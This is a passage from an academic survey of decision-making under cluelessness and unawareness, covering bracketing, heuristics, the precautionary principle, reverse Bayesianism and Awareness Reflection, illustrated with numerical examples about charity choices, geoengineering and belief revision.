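Like Lewis, they use the example of choosing between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and donating to Make-A-Wish. The choice affects a child at risk of malaria, a child who would like a wish granted, and future generations, whom they treat as a single beneficiary.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
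|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Give to wish charity | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the chance that resources run out is 0.3 if she pays for the wish. Saving lives increases the population, which might use up resources faster or speed up technological progress, so with the malaria gift the chance could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. (Kollin and colleagues start this range at 0.3, but then the malaria gift could never be the better one for the future, and the effect would be unfavourable rather than unclear.)

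The future is then worth 5 with the wish gift and between −70 and 20 with the malaria gift. Adding the children gives totals of 6 for the wish gift and −60 to 30 for the malaria gift, so the two gifts are incomparable.

To bracket, the donor compares the gifts' effects on one beneficiary at a time. The malaria gift is better for the first child by 10, and the wish gift is better for the second by 1. Neither gift is better for the future under every reasonable weighting, so she sets the future aside, which leaves the malaria gift better by 9.

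The general version starts with the value of an act *a* for a group of beneficiaries S, under a weighting P:

V(a, S) = Σ P(w | a) × (total welfare of the members of S in w), summed over the possible worlds w

The comparison between two acts is *determinate* for S if one act is at least as good as the other for S under every weighting. Bracketing bases the choice only on groups for which the comparison is determinate.

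### Why this differs from assuming that unknown effects cancel

If the donor brackets, she keeps the whole range for the difference in effects on the future, from −75 to 15, and concludes only that those effects give her no reason to prefer either gift. She could reach the same answer by assuming that the effects cancel out, but that would set the difference at exactly zero, and she has no evidence for zero over any other number in the range.

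The two approaches can lead to different choices when there are more than two options. Here the agent can't say anything about the probability of an event E:

| | Person 1 | Person 2, if E happens | Person 2, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| *b* | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| *c* | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether *a* or *b* is better for person 2, so the effect on person 1 decides in favour of *a*. For the same reason, *b* ranks above *c*. But *c* is better than *a* for person 2 by at least 8 whatever happens, and this outweighs person 1's loss of 2. So *a* ranks above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. This couldn't happen if the agent ranked the acts by giving each a single number.

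Circular rankings can leave her worse off. Suppose she holds *a*, and a trader offers her first a slightly worse version of *a*, then *b*, then *c*, stopping as soon as she accepts. She foresees that she would take *c* over *a* at the last step, so she would take *b* at the second step to avoid ending up with *c*. She therefore takes the worse version of *a* at the first step to avoid ending up with *b*, even though she could have kept *a* itself.

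Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her first discard every plan that includes a choice she can see is worse in total. This rules out accepting the worse version of *a*, because she could get *c* instead, and it also rules out refusing *c* at the end. She then uses bracketing to choose *b* from the remaining plans. They aren't confident that this is the best repair. In particular, it may not require her to gather information that would make an unclear effect clear, even when she obviously should.

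DiGiovanni has doubted whether a verdict reached by bracketing deserves as much weight as one reached when the other effects really do cancel, since he still cares about the effects he has set aside. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) replies with a case of ordinary uncertainty. An act saves a life and also has a well-established 50% chance of doing enormous good and a 50% chance of doing equally enormous harm. Most people would choose the act because it saves a life, although they know that one of the enormous effects will occur. The reply is only partly convincing, because the agent in that case expects the act to do more good than harm overall, whereas someone who brackets does not.

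### One person at a time, or the largest group?

An aid group must choose between two irrigation schemes for three farmers, and can't say how likely it is that the rains will come early. The farmers are invented, but the numbers are from Kollin and colleagues:

| | Ada | Ben, early rains | Ben, late rains | Cal, early rains | Cal, late rains | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
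| Scheme B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ada is clearly better off with A. Ben is better off with A only if the chance of early rains is above 2/3, and Cal only if it is below 1/3, so the group can't judge which scheme is better for Ben or Cal.

*Bottom-up* bracketing considers each person separately. It sets Ben and Cal aside and recommends A for Ada's sake. *Top-down* bracketing looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is determinate. All three farmers form such a group, because B produces 20 units and A produces 11 whatever the weather, so top-down bracketing recommends B. If several groups can't be enlarged without making the comparison indeterminate, one act ranks above another only if at least one of these groups favours it and none favours the other.

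Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can recommend an act that is certain to produce less total welfare. Impartial Partially defends the bottom-up version in an essay that came joint second in the 2026 competition on cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). On this view, if altruism is concern for individuals, the aid group should ask who could object to its choice. Ada could object to B, but given what the group believes, neither Ben nor Cal could object to A. Adding up Ben's and Cal's welfare before comparing the schemes creates an objection to A that neither of them has.

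"Impartial Partially" supports this with an infinite case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at every level, so someone who looks only at the overall distribution will see no improvement, though everyone is much better off.

The case shows that it can matter who gets what, but not that the aid group should ignore a total it knows for certain. One of the competition's judges also saw a problem with the idea of an objection. If we use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 units under scheme B, then Twiggy is Cal if the rains come early and Ben if they come late, and scheme A is certain to leave Twiggy 20 units worse off. So whether anyone can object to A depends on how we identify people. Ben and Cal would also both prefer B if they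 could agree beforehand to share their gains equally, since each would then get 10 units rather than 5. The top-down answer seems better in this example.

### Dividing up the consequences

Both versions depend on what counts as a beneficiary. A commenter on the prize-winning essay imagined an act that gives someone a tasty snack but leaves broken glass in the ground, which will badly cut somebody in a hundred years. The act also slightly raises or lowers the chance of a long dictatorship, and nobody can judge which.

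Suppose the snack is worth 1, the cut is worth −20, and the effect on the rest of the injured person's life through the dictatorship is somewhere between −100 and 100. The person who eats the snack will die before any dictatorship begins.

| How to divide the consequences | Effects that count | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| By whole lives | Snack (+1). The injured person's life as a whole changes by −120 to +80, so it is set aside. | Eat the snack |
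| By moments within lives | Snack (+1) and cut (−20) | Don't eat it |
| By place and time, in small regions | Snack (+1) and cut (−20) | Don't eat it |
| By place and time, with the town's whole next century as one region | Snack (+1). The region with the injury also includes the dictatorship's effects. | Eat the snack |

For the last row, the snack is eaten just before that century begins.

"Impartial Partially" answers that if it is really unclear whether the injured person's life will go worse, she has no objection based on her welfare, and that other moral reasons forbid injuring her. But it also accepts that the same argument could be made for moments rather than whole lives. DiGiovanni finds moments more plausible. Most people would probably say the cut should count, which favours moments, though their judgement may come from the rule against injuring people rather than from a view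 about how to divide consequences.

Another problem is that almost anything a person does can affect when children are conceived, and so which people will exist. Suppose we count not existing as a welfare level of zero. Then A is better for everyone who will have a happy life only if the donor chooses A, and likewise for B. Both groups may be vast, and if she can't tell which has more at stake, bracketing doesn't tell her which option to choose.

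Regions of space and time avoid this, because they exist whatever she does. She can ask whether a region will contain more or less welfare without asking whose it is, and set the region aside if she can't tell. Clifton, who also wrote an informal introduction to the theory, *Bracketing cluelessness* (2025), sees a trade-off here. Persons may give little guidance. Regions give more, but unlike persons they don't seem to matter morally in themselves.

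*Impartial Partially* accepts that bracketing should not always give a verdict. If there are people with serious objections on both sides and nobody can weigh those objections against each other, "no verdict" may be the right answer. This position is consistent, but it may not help the malaria donor. Her gift probably benefits some people in the far future and harms others, and if they all count, she still has no verdict on whether to give.

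### Near-term and long-term causes

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours causes whose benefits arrive soon, because people can often tell which of two acts is better for those alive today but can rarely tell which is better for those in the far future. They don't claim that near effects are always clearer than distant ones. Someone who brackets sets aside any effect she can't judge, even one next week, so she isn't discounting the future for being distant.

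Greaves and MacAskill dispute that the far future is this unclear. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. That would be one life per $100,000, much worse than a malaria charity that saves a life for a few thousand dollars. If even the most pessimistic reasonable estimate is far better than one life per $100,000, a donor doesn't need to ignore the far future, and its effects will usually determine which option is better because more lives are at stake.

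Kollin and colleagues call it unjustified to be confident, as some longtermists are, that lock-in makes the far future easier to assess. These longtermists reason that the consequences of an event such as extinction are predictable. But even if a donor knows which lock-in events are good, she may not know which acts make them more likely. Kollin and colleagues take several examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. Kollin and colleagues add that unawareness should make the range of reasonable probabilities even wider.

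These examples make it plausible that the range includes harm. A longtermist can reply that each example concerns a particular intervention, and that a donor can look for another with fewer ways to backfire. Besides doubt about the long term, the near-term conclusion also requires a way of dividing consequences that lets the donor set the far future aside. Dividing them by region is the most convenient way, but it is also the hardest to defend.

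### Rules and virtues

A donor can also choose on grounds such as honesty or kindness, as DiGiovanni allows. She can tell whether a campaign's leaflet is honest without knowing how the world will look in a thousand years.

If she values honesty for its own sake, this justifies her choice, but it doesn't show that the choice has the best consequences. If she values it only because she believes it improves the far future, she needs a reason for that belief, and her unawareness is as much of a problem as before.

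Rules also leave many choices open. If two charities are both honest, a rule against deception won't help a donor choose between them, and a duty to do good still requires working out which does more. A rule can also fail if the concepts it uses are inadequate. "Keep foul air away from the sick" sounded sensible in 1840, when many doctors believed that foul air caused disease.

### Simple heuristics

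A *heuristic* is a simple method of deciding that leaves out some information, such as taking the first option that is good enough. In a 2020 working paper, *Heuristics for Clueless Agents*, the philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argue that people can often reasonably use heuristics that simplify or ignore long-run effects. They distinguish choosing the best act from deciding sensibly, which someone with limited time and information can do without knowing whether her choice was the best one.

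Ignoring information can even make a decision more accurate. Suppose a town has five years of flood records and wants to predict flooding in the sixth. A complicated curve can pass through all five points and still give an absurd prediction, because it fits both the underlying pattern and the random variation in those years. The average of the five may predict better. Statisticians call the curve's problem *overfitting*, and a detailed model of the next thousand years could easily have it.

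The town can wait a year and see whether the average works, but nobody can check whether a heuristic leads to the best total consequences over a thousand years. A heuristic's success in ordinary decisions is therefore weak evidence that it does.

Another defence of simple methods is that long chains of reasoning are likely to contain a mistake. If each step has a 50% chance of being right, an effect that depends on five steps has only about a 3% chance of happening. DiGiovanni replies that there may be many such effects, and some may be enormous. Direct effects outweigh the complicated ones only if the complicated ones nearly cancel out or are very unlikely even taken together, and he sees no reason to assume either. His reply is a strong objection to the claim that simple methods find the act with the best consequences, but it doesn't refute Thorstad and Mogensen's more modest claim that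 a donor who uses a heuristic may be deciding sensibly.

### The precautionary principle

In 2013, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defended a form of the precautionary principle for people who know their awareness is limited. Such a person can't name a possibility she has missed, but she can infer that she is probably missing something, because she can remember being surprised before and can see other people overlook things.

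Grant and Quiggin treat the principle as a constraint on maximising expected value. The agent first rules out acts that leave her open to unfavourable surprises, then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. Suppose a farmer values a familiar pesticide at 10 and a new one at 12, counting only the effects she can describe. If she thinks only the new one could have bad effects nobody has foreseen, she keeps using the old one.

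Unlike a planner who uses a catch-all column, she doesn't have to give the unforeseen effects a probability or a value. She only has to judge which acts are exposed to them. But if she applies the principle strictly, she will reject the new pesticide even if its known benefits are worth 1,000. She will also have to reject every option if all of them are exposed, as in the geoengineering case.

How far precaution is justified therefore depends on whether the historical record shows that surprises from a certain kind of act tend to be bad, and worse than those from the alternatives. If the farmer has good evidence of this, the principle justifies her choice. Without it, the principle still gives her a way to choose, but so would a rule that favoured whatever was new.

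### Setting aside whole moral views

Anyone who uses one of these guides and still cares about the impartial good has to combine the two. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) starts with the example of kicking a puppy. The kick might so upset a bystander who works on AI safety that she works harder and prevents human extinction, or it might have the opposite effect. An impartial altruist who can't weigh these possibilities can't say that kicking the puppy has worse consequences than leaving it alone.

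Most people who find this argument plausible also give some weight to other moral views, such as "follow your conscience". A common proposal is to multiply each view's score for an action by the weight one gives that view, then add the results. Suppose someone gives the impartial view a weight of 0.9 and conscience a weight of 0.1. Compared with leaving the puppy alone, kicking it scores −10 on the conscience view and anywhere from −100 to 100 on the impartial view. The total then ranges from −91 to 89, so the combined calculation, like the impartial view alone, doesn't settle whether kicking the puppy is better or worse than leaving it alone.

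*Metanormative bracketing* applies top-down bracketing to moral views instead of beneficiaries. The agent looks for the largest groups of views that give a verdict when combined. Here the only such group is conscience by itself, so she leaves the puppy alone. When several views remain, she still weighs how much is at stake on each. A simpler method, in which each view "votes" for every act it permits, would lose this information. Under it, someone who is 51% confident that shrimp hardly matter would eat them for a small pleasure, even if she gives the other 49% to a view on which this is seriously wrong. For choices among more than two acts, DiGiovanni suggests adding up the margins by which each act wins or loses against the others.

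There is then a principled reason not to kick the puppy, but it comes from the remaining views rather than from a judgment that kicking it would make the world worse overall. The justification is therefore only as good as those views.

DiGiovanni argues that a moral view is a natural unit for bracketing, because people already compare views by what each one recommends. If a view gives no objection to either act, it shouldn't affect the choice between them. Impartial Partially points out that this reasoning fits the bottom-up version better, since the top-down version can keep a view that has no verdict of its own whenever the combined group has one. Views, like beneficiaries, can also be counted in more than one way, because a single view could be treated as two variants.

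Metanormative bracketing doesn't clearly favour near-term causes. Suppose a donor is choosing between malaria nets and AI safety. She gives a weight of 0.08 to bracketing by moments, which favours the nets by 10, and 0.02 to relying on best guesses about the far future, which favours AI safety by 1,000. She gives the rest to the impartial view, which she sets aside because it gives no verdict. Multiplying weight by value then gives 0.8 for the nets and 20 for AI safety. DiGiovanni acknowledges that views favouring the long term may win because the stakes are higher on those views. He leans towards near-term causes because he thinks the reasons for bracketing are better than those for relying on best guesses, but he isn't confident. The calculation also requires the two views to share a scale of value, and he doesn't assume that moral views always do.

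## Can present beliefs be tied to beliefs held after the concepts change?

A planner who allows for possibilities she has not imagined, or who leaves a decision to her successors, is relying on beliefs that people will hold once they understand more. If a change of concepts could alter beliefs in any way, she could infer nothing about those later beliefs from her present estimates. Philosophers and economists have therefore looked for rules that connect the beliefs people hold before such a change to the ones they hold after it.

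### Why ordinary updating gives no answer

The standard rule for learning from evidence is *conditionalisation*. When an agent learns that E is true, her new credence in X should be the share of her old credence in E that also belonged to X:

new P(X) = P(X and E) / P(E)

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the example of guessing the politics of a friend called Jan. Your credences are 3/12 for liberal, 2/12 for centrist and 7/12 for conservative. If you learn that Jan isn't a conservative, they become 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist, so the ratio between those two is still 3 to 2.

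Now suppose you learn nothing about Jan, but it occurs to you for the first time that Jan might be a leftist. You had no credence in that, so you have nothing to put into the formula. Treating your earlier credence as zero doesn't help, because conditionalisation can never raise a credence from zero. You would have to remain certain that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative.

### Keeping the old ratios

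Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this case. Conditionalisation preserves the ratios between the possibilities that remain when the list shrinks, and their rule preserves the ratios between the old possibilities when the list grows. If A and B exclude each other and both had some credence before, then:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P stands for the agent's credences before her awareness grows, and P⁺ for her credences afterwards. Suppose the tenant from the earlier example has a credence of 0.6 that the rent will rise. When it occurs to them that the landlord might sell, they give a sale a credence of 0.25.

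| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent rises | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Rent stays the same or falls | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Flat is sold | not considered | 0.25 |

The ratio of the first two is still 3 to 2. If the tenant then thinks of interest rates, which split each row in two, each row's total stays the same.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. They assume that the person maximises expected value before and after the discovery, and that her attitude to known risks stays the same. They also assume that when two acts have the same results in all the new states, she ranks them as she did before. Together, these assumptions imply that the old ratios can't change.

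The rule doesn't determine the 0.25. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's initial credences either. Others have tried to narrow the range. For example, *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that restricts how the person may revise her beliefs.

If the rule were correct, it would be very useful to a planner, because a discovery could lower the probability of everything on her list but never change how likely the items were relative to one another.

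### When the new possibility is evidence about the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule isn't always correct. In one of their examples, your partner has told you she is working late, and you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone mentions a possibility that hadn't occurred to you, that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday.

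Suppose, using invented numbers, that your credence was 0.8 that they were having an affair and 0.2 that they were just friends, and that your credence that they are planning a party is now 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that they would plan a party only if they were just friends.

| | Before | After: party | After: no party | After: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
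| Friendship | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The ratio of confidence in an affair to confidence in a friendship has gone from 4:1 to 2:3, and this doesn't seem irrational. Similarly, physicists before Einstein had views about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and their relative confidence in those views changed when they became aware of special relativity and accepted it.

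A defender could weaken the rule. The ratio in the "no party" column is still 4 to 1, so perhaps only the credences conditional on the old assumptions have to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson call this *Awareness Rigidity*. They think it may hold for expansions but fails for refinements. In their example, you are going to a cinema that shows only foreign films, and you wonder whether tonight's will be a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that your enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is. You expect the owner to choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. But "thriller or comedy" still covers every case, so Awareness Rigidity would require your credences in the two to stay the same.

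One might object that you had this evidence about the owner all along and failed to use it. Steele and Stefánsson can accept that, because you discovered the failure only by becoming more aware. They reject as ad hoc the reply that awareness first grows without changing the ratios and a separate piece of learning then changes them, because nothing happens between the two steps that could prompt the second.

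Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version of the rule. The ratio of the agent's credence in A to her credence in B stays the same if the new possibility favours neither over the other, and if her credences in A and B, given her old assumptions, haven't changed. For example, the chance that the landlord will sell has no bearing on whether the new neighbours will be noisy. But these conditions logically guarantee the result, so the restricted rule only describes when the ratios stay fixed. They conclude that there is no general requirement on how credences should change when awareness grows.

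### Two cases with the same structure

The philosopher Anna Mahtani describes two cases in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* that make the rule hard to repair. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and have a credence of 0.5 that it is Bob and 0.5 that it is the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realise that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

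Suppose you give the new possibility a credence of 0.2 in each case. These seem to be the sensible results:

| | Singer in the shower | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| After | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

Considering the possible tenant lowers your credence in both the landlord and Bob, but considering Stonehenge lowers only your credence in the lion. Your old credences had the same pattern in both cases, so no rule based only on those credences can give both results.

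Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes even to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A guest visiting Bob's flat for the first time might be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished, although neither had thought of the possibility. Such attitudes could also explain how people's credences change. The account is plausible for possibilities that have merely slipped someone's mind, but Mahtani doesn't try to apply it to radically new concepts, which matter most for long-run plans.

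Richard Bradley has separate rules for the two kinds of awareness growth. When new possibilities are added, the agent keeps the ratios between her old credences. When old possibilities are divided more finely, she keeps her old credences in them. These rules would give the right results if we could treat the singer case as an expansion and the coin case as a refinement. But each case can be read either way. In the singer case, for example, the other tenant is both a new person and a new way for the singer to be a tenant. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by having the agent first revise her set of possibilities and then extend her beliefs to the new set. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

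De Canson holds that a rational agent always leaves some credence for what she has missed. This would remove the difficulty about zero credences, but it doesn't help with the film, where the old list was already complete.

### When old beliefs lose their authority

Pettigrew takes a different approach. He examines six arguments for conditionalisation and asks what each would imply if it were applied to awareness growth. They all support the same rule for new evidence, but three different answers for new possibilities:

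- Anything goes.
- The old credences must be a weighted average of the credences the agent might come to have.
- The agent must keep all her old credences, at least when the new possibilities only refine the old ones.

Pettigrew finds the last answer too strict. Suppose you have no idea how common different political views are, so you give credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have done if you had known about them at the start. This raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew defends this even though ordoliberals are only a subgroup of liberals, because how people classify political views is no evidence of how many people hold them.

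The weighted-average answer seems too weak to him because an agent can offset almost any strange response to one discovery with an equally strange response to another discovery she might have made.

Pettigrew's own view is that a person's old credences guide her only while she still sees the world through them. A discovery may make her reconsider them. Someone with credences of 1/3 in each of the three original positions would pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each position, that pay £3 if they win. If the list is complete, she breaks even. Once she realises that Jan might be a leftist, she can see that she might lose £3 and has no chance of a gain, which is a good reason to replace those credences. Such a discovery usually affects only some of her beliefs, so she keeps those about what she had for breakfast. But Pettigrew thinks that no norm determines when a discovery *should* make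 her stop relying on her old credences.

*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper 2025) shows that even a little doubt about one's credences can break the reverse Bayesian rule that discoveries should preserve the ratios between them. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a set of credences that makes two events equally likely, and 10% confident in a set that makes the first event twice as likely as the second. She acts on the set in which she has most confidence. After a discovery, there may be ten reasonable ways to extend the first set and only one way to extend the second. If she divides her 90% equally among the ten, each gets 9%, so she acts on the extension of the second set, which has 10%. The ratio she acts on changes from 1:1 to 2:1, even though every extension preserves the ratios of the original set.

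This depends on choosing the single most probable set. If she averaged over all the sets, the average ratio would stay the same. Schipper still expects reverse Bayesianism to succeed in economics, because it makes people with different levels of awareness easier to compare.

### Matching present beliefs to expected later ones

Even if no rule governs how beliefs change after a discovery, there may be one for someone who expects a discovery. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle they call *Awareness Reflection*:

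P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A)

In this formula, the P⁺ after the bar stands for the proposition that the agent will have credences P⁺ once she is more aware, and will be just as rational and well informed in other respects. Conditional on this proposition, her present credence in A should equal her later one. She usually doesn't know which credences she will come to have, so her present credence in A should equal her expected later credence, which is the average of the credences she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

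The informal argument is that an agent's later self is exactly like her except for being more aware, so it would be odd for her not to trust its judgement. So if she expects to become more confident of something, she should be more confident of it now.

Suppose you are deciding whether to go to the beach or stay home. Your credence is 0.4 that it will be sunny, 0.4 that it will be cloudy, and 0.2 that there will be some other weather you haven't thought of, which is in fact mist. You think that becoming aware of this other weather will lead you to one of two equally likely sets of credences.

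| | Now | First later set | Second later set | Expected later credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clouded | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Something else | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

You satisfy Awareness Reflection even though you are certain that the ratio of your credence in sunny to your credence in clouded will change from 1:1 to either 3:1 or 1:3. The principle therefore allows violations of reverse Bayesianism, even ones the agent can foresee.

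Steele and Stefánsson also offer a betting argument. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that you will end up with the second later set, in which sunny has 0.2. But even on the supposition that you will, your present credence in sunny is 0.4. A bookmaker can then sell you three bets at prices you consider fair:

| Bet | Price | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | £100 if you come to have the second set and it is sunny |
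| 2 | £20 | £40 if you don't come to have the second set |
| 3 | £10 | £20 if you do come to have it |

You have paid £50. If you don't acquire the second set, you receive £40 and lose £10. If you do, you receive £20 from the third bet. The bookmaker then offers you another £20 for a promise to pay him £100 if it is sunny, which is a fair price at your new credence of 0.2. That promise cancels your first bet, so you lose £10 in this case too.

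The argument applies only if you have credences about your own later credences. You don't need to know what you will discover, since you can expect your credence in sunshine to change without being able to name mist. But you must also be certain that the only change will be a growth in awareness. The principle doesn't require you to trust your later self if drugs have altered your judgement or an upheaval has fundamentally changed your system of beliefs.

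This last condition is hard to apply. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent can't identify such an upheaval by how much she expects her credences to change, because there is no general mark of a stable change. They suggest she look instead at how the later beliefs will come about. But if a discovery makes her abandon her old credences in the way Pettigrew describes, it is unclear whether she has suffered an upheaval or merely learned something important. If the principle excludes such cases, it doesn't apply to many of the discoveries that matter most.

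Awareness Reflection also assumes that the later self still has credences in the old propositions. A sanitary board in the 1840s could have asked how confident its successors would be that a sewer would prevent cholera, but it would have learned little by asking how much miasma they would expect the sewer to remove, because they would have stopped using the concept of miasma.

### Paying to restrain a wiser self

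Steele and Stefánsson extend the principle to preferences. If you predict that you will only become more aware, you shouldn't also predict that your ranking of two acts will change. Suppose you now prefer the beach but predict that you will prefer to stay at home once you can name the missing kind of weather. You should then be willing to pay something today to make sure you can't stay at home. You would be paying to act on less information, which seems irrational.

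Restraining one's later self sometimes makes sense. A father of small children might have a vasectomy because he expects to want another child once he has forgotten the sleepless nights. He knows more about those nights now than he will later. A commitment can also help by changing what other people do, as in the game of Chicken, but that reason doesn't apply when the outcome depends only on the weather.

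The policymaker would deploy solar geoengineering in every event she can describe but decides against it overall. Under the principle, she can't justify this by saying that she considers deployment the better choice now but expects to turn against it later. If she expects to turn against it merely by becoming more aware, the value she now assigns to the catch-all should already reflect that.

### When the later self has different values

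Laurie Paul's work on *transformative experiences* is about choices in which people can't easily defer to their later selves. Someone who becomes a parent, or who gains sight after being blind, learns what the experience is like only by having it, and may also come to care about different things. Paul argues that the principles of rational choice give no guidance on such decisions.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that the change can be radical but not that it makes rational choice impossible. They treat it as a growth in awareness. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still allows them to function reasonably well, or realise that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy company. Beforehand, they can use the average of the values they might later give to an outcome, weighted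 by how likely each is:

v(outcome) = Σ P(v⁺) × v⁺(outcome)

Here v is the person's present scale of value, and each v⁺ is a scale they might have once they are more aware. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.7 chance she would come to value the unknown part of parenthood at 20, and a 0.3 chance she would value it at −30. Its present value to her should then be 14 − 9 = 5. This simple version assumes that she doesn't expect her credences about events to change and doesn't mind which scale of value she ends up with. She can estimate the chances partly by watching people like herself who have had children.

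If the experience might change her fundamental values, Steele and Stefánsson advise her to defer only to later selves she considers more enlightened. They think anyone should have at least a little confidence in becoming wiser in an orderly way. But if she thinks this has only a 1% chance of happening, the formula makes her present value depend entirely on selves she will almost certainly not become. She also needs a standard for which selves count as more enlightened. If she uses her present values, she may exclude any later self who has learned that those values were mistaken.

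Paul's alternative is to rely on the value of discovery itself. Steele and Stefánsson regard this as a last resort because it reduces everything unknown about the outcome to the surprise of finding out.

### What this means for plans

Awareness Reflection supports treating the value of the catch-all as an estimate rather than a feeling. If a policymaker sets the advantage of deployment in the unimagined cases at −60, she must expect the values she would give if she knew more to average −60. Others can then ask why she expects this. But two policymakers who choose −60 and −120 can both satisfy the principle, provided each expects her later values to average the one she chose. The principle can reveal an inconsistency between present and expected later beliefs, but it can't show that either is accurate.

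The value of delaying a choice depends on how much your beliefs might vary later. Suppose the beach is worth 10 if it is sunny and 0 otherwise, and staying at home is worth 4.5. Your credence in sunshine is now 0.4, so the beach is worth 4, and if you decide now you stay at home. Suppose also that when you become more aware, your credence is equally likely to become 0.6 or 0.2. If you can wait until then, you will go to the beach at 0.6, when it is worth 6, and stay at home at 0.2. The average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 5.25, so waiting is worth an extra 0.75. If you were sure that your credences would stay the same, as reverse Bayesianism requires here, you would gain nothing by waiting. Reverse Bayesianism fails as a general rule, which strengthens the case for keeping options open, as long as you trust the later credences.

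That trust is easiest to justify when the planner herself will make the later decision, a year older and better informed. Successors in the year 3000 will be different people, and their values may have changed for reasons unrelated to any discovery. To defer to them, a planner would need to distinguish what they have learned from other changes in what they want, and she has no obvious way to do that in advance.

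Part of the dispute depends on the older question of whether a body of evidence supports only one rational set of credences. As Pettigrew points out, some philosophers think it does. If they are right, an agent who thinks of a new possibility should adopt the credences that her evidence supports, and she needs no rule connecting old credences to new ones. If they are wrong, supporters of Awareness Reflection still need a way to distinguish greater awareness from a mere change of outlook, without assuming that the planner's present outlook is correct. Records of how people expected their beliefs to shift after a discovery, and of how they did shift, would also help. They couldn't show what rationality requires, but they could show whether people can make the predictions that the principle relies on.

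## Do past surprises say anything about future ones?

A policymaker who sets the advantage of geoengineering at −60 in the events she can't describe is making a claim about future surprises, and any evidence she has for it must come from past ones. Suppose again that deployment is better than refraining by 10 units in every event she can describe. Philosophers and economists have defended four views that bear on *d*, the advantage of deployment in the events she can't describe.

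| View | What she should conclude |
|---|---|
| Unknown effects cancel out. | *d* is 0. |
| Known effects are a fair sample of unknown ones. | *d* is about +10. |
| Similar past decisions show which way surprises tend to go. | *d* is negative if the surprises from large new technologies have mostly been bad. |
| The evidence is too biased, and too unlike the far future, to say. | No single value of *d* is justified, and she may not even know its sign. |

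### Do unknown effects cancel out?

In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves defended the idea of cancelling for one kind of case. If you help an old person across the road, you hold up the traffic, which may change when a couple conceives a child, and that child may become a dictator. But walking past could just as easily lead to a dictator. Every such story has an opposite that is exactly as well supported, so you can ignore both. Greaves didn't extend this to cases where there are particular reasons to expect effects in different directions, such as the effects of saving lives on population.

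DiGiovanni argues that unimagined possibilities don't stay balanced after even a single discovery. Suppose the advocate for digital minds assumes that whatever she has missed favours her campaign exactly as much as it counts against it. Then it occurs to her that public sympathy might help AI systems with harmful aims to take control. This adds a consideration to her list, and it is also evidence about what is still missing. She now has no reason to think that the remainder is exactly balanced.

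It is hard even to say whether the remaining surprises are more likely to be bad or good. Suppose surprises are like balls drawn from a bag, with black for bad and white for good. If the bag starts with five of each and you draw a black ball without putting it back, the chance that the next is black falls from 1/2 to 4/9. If you instead start out thinking every proportion of black to white is equally likely, the same draw raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3. The advocate doesn't know which case is more like her situation.

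The best reply is that an estimate can be balanced before a discovery and unbalanced after it. A fair bet on a coin has an expected value of zero before the toss, even though the bettor is certain to win or lose money. Awareness Reflection requires only that the advocate's present estimate of the unknown effects equal the average of the estimates she might later make. So a discovery she hasn't made yet can't show that zero is the wrong estimate now.

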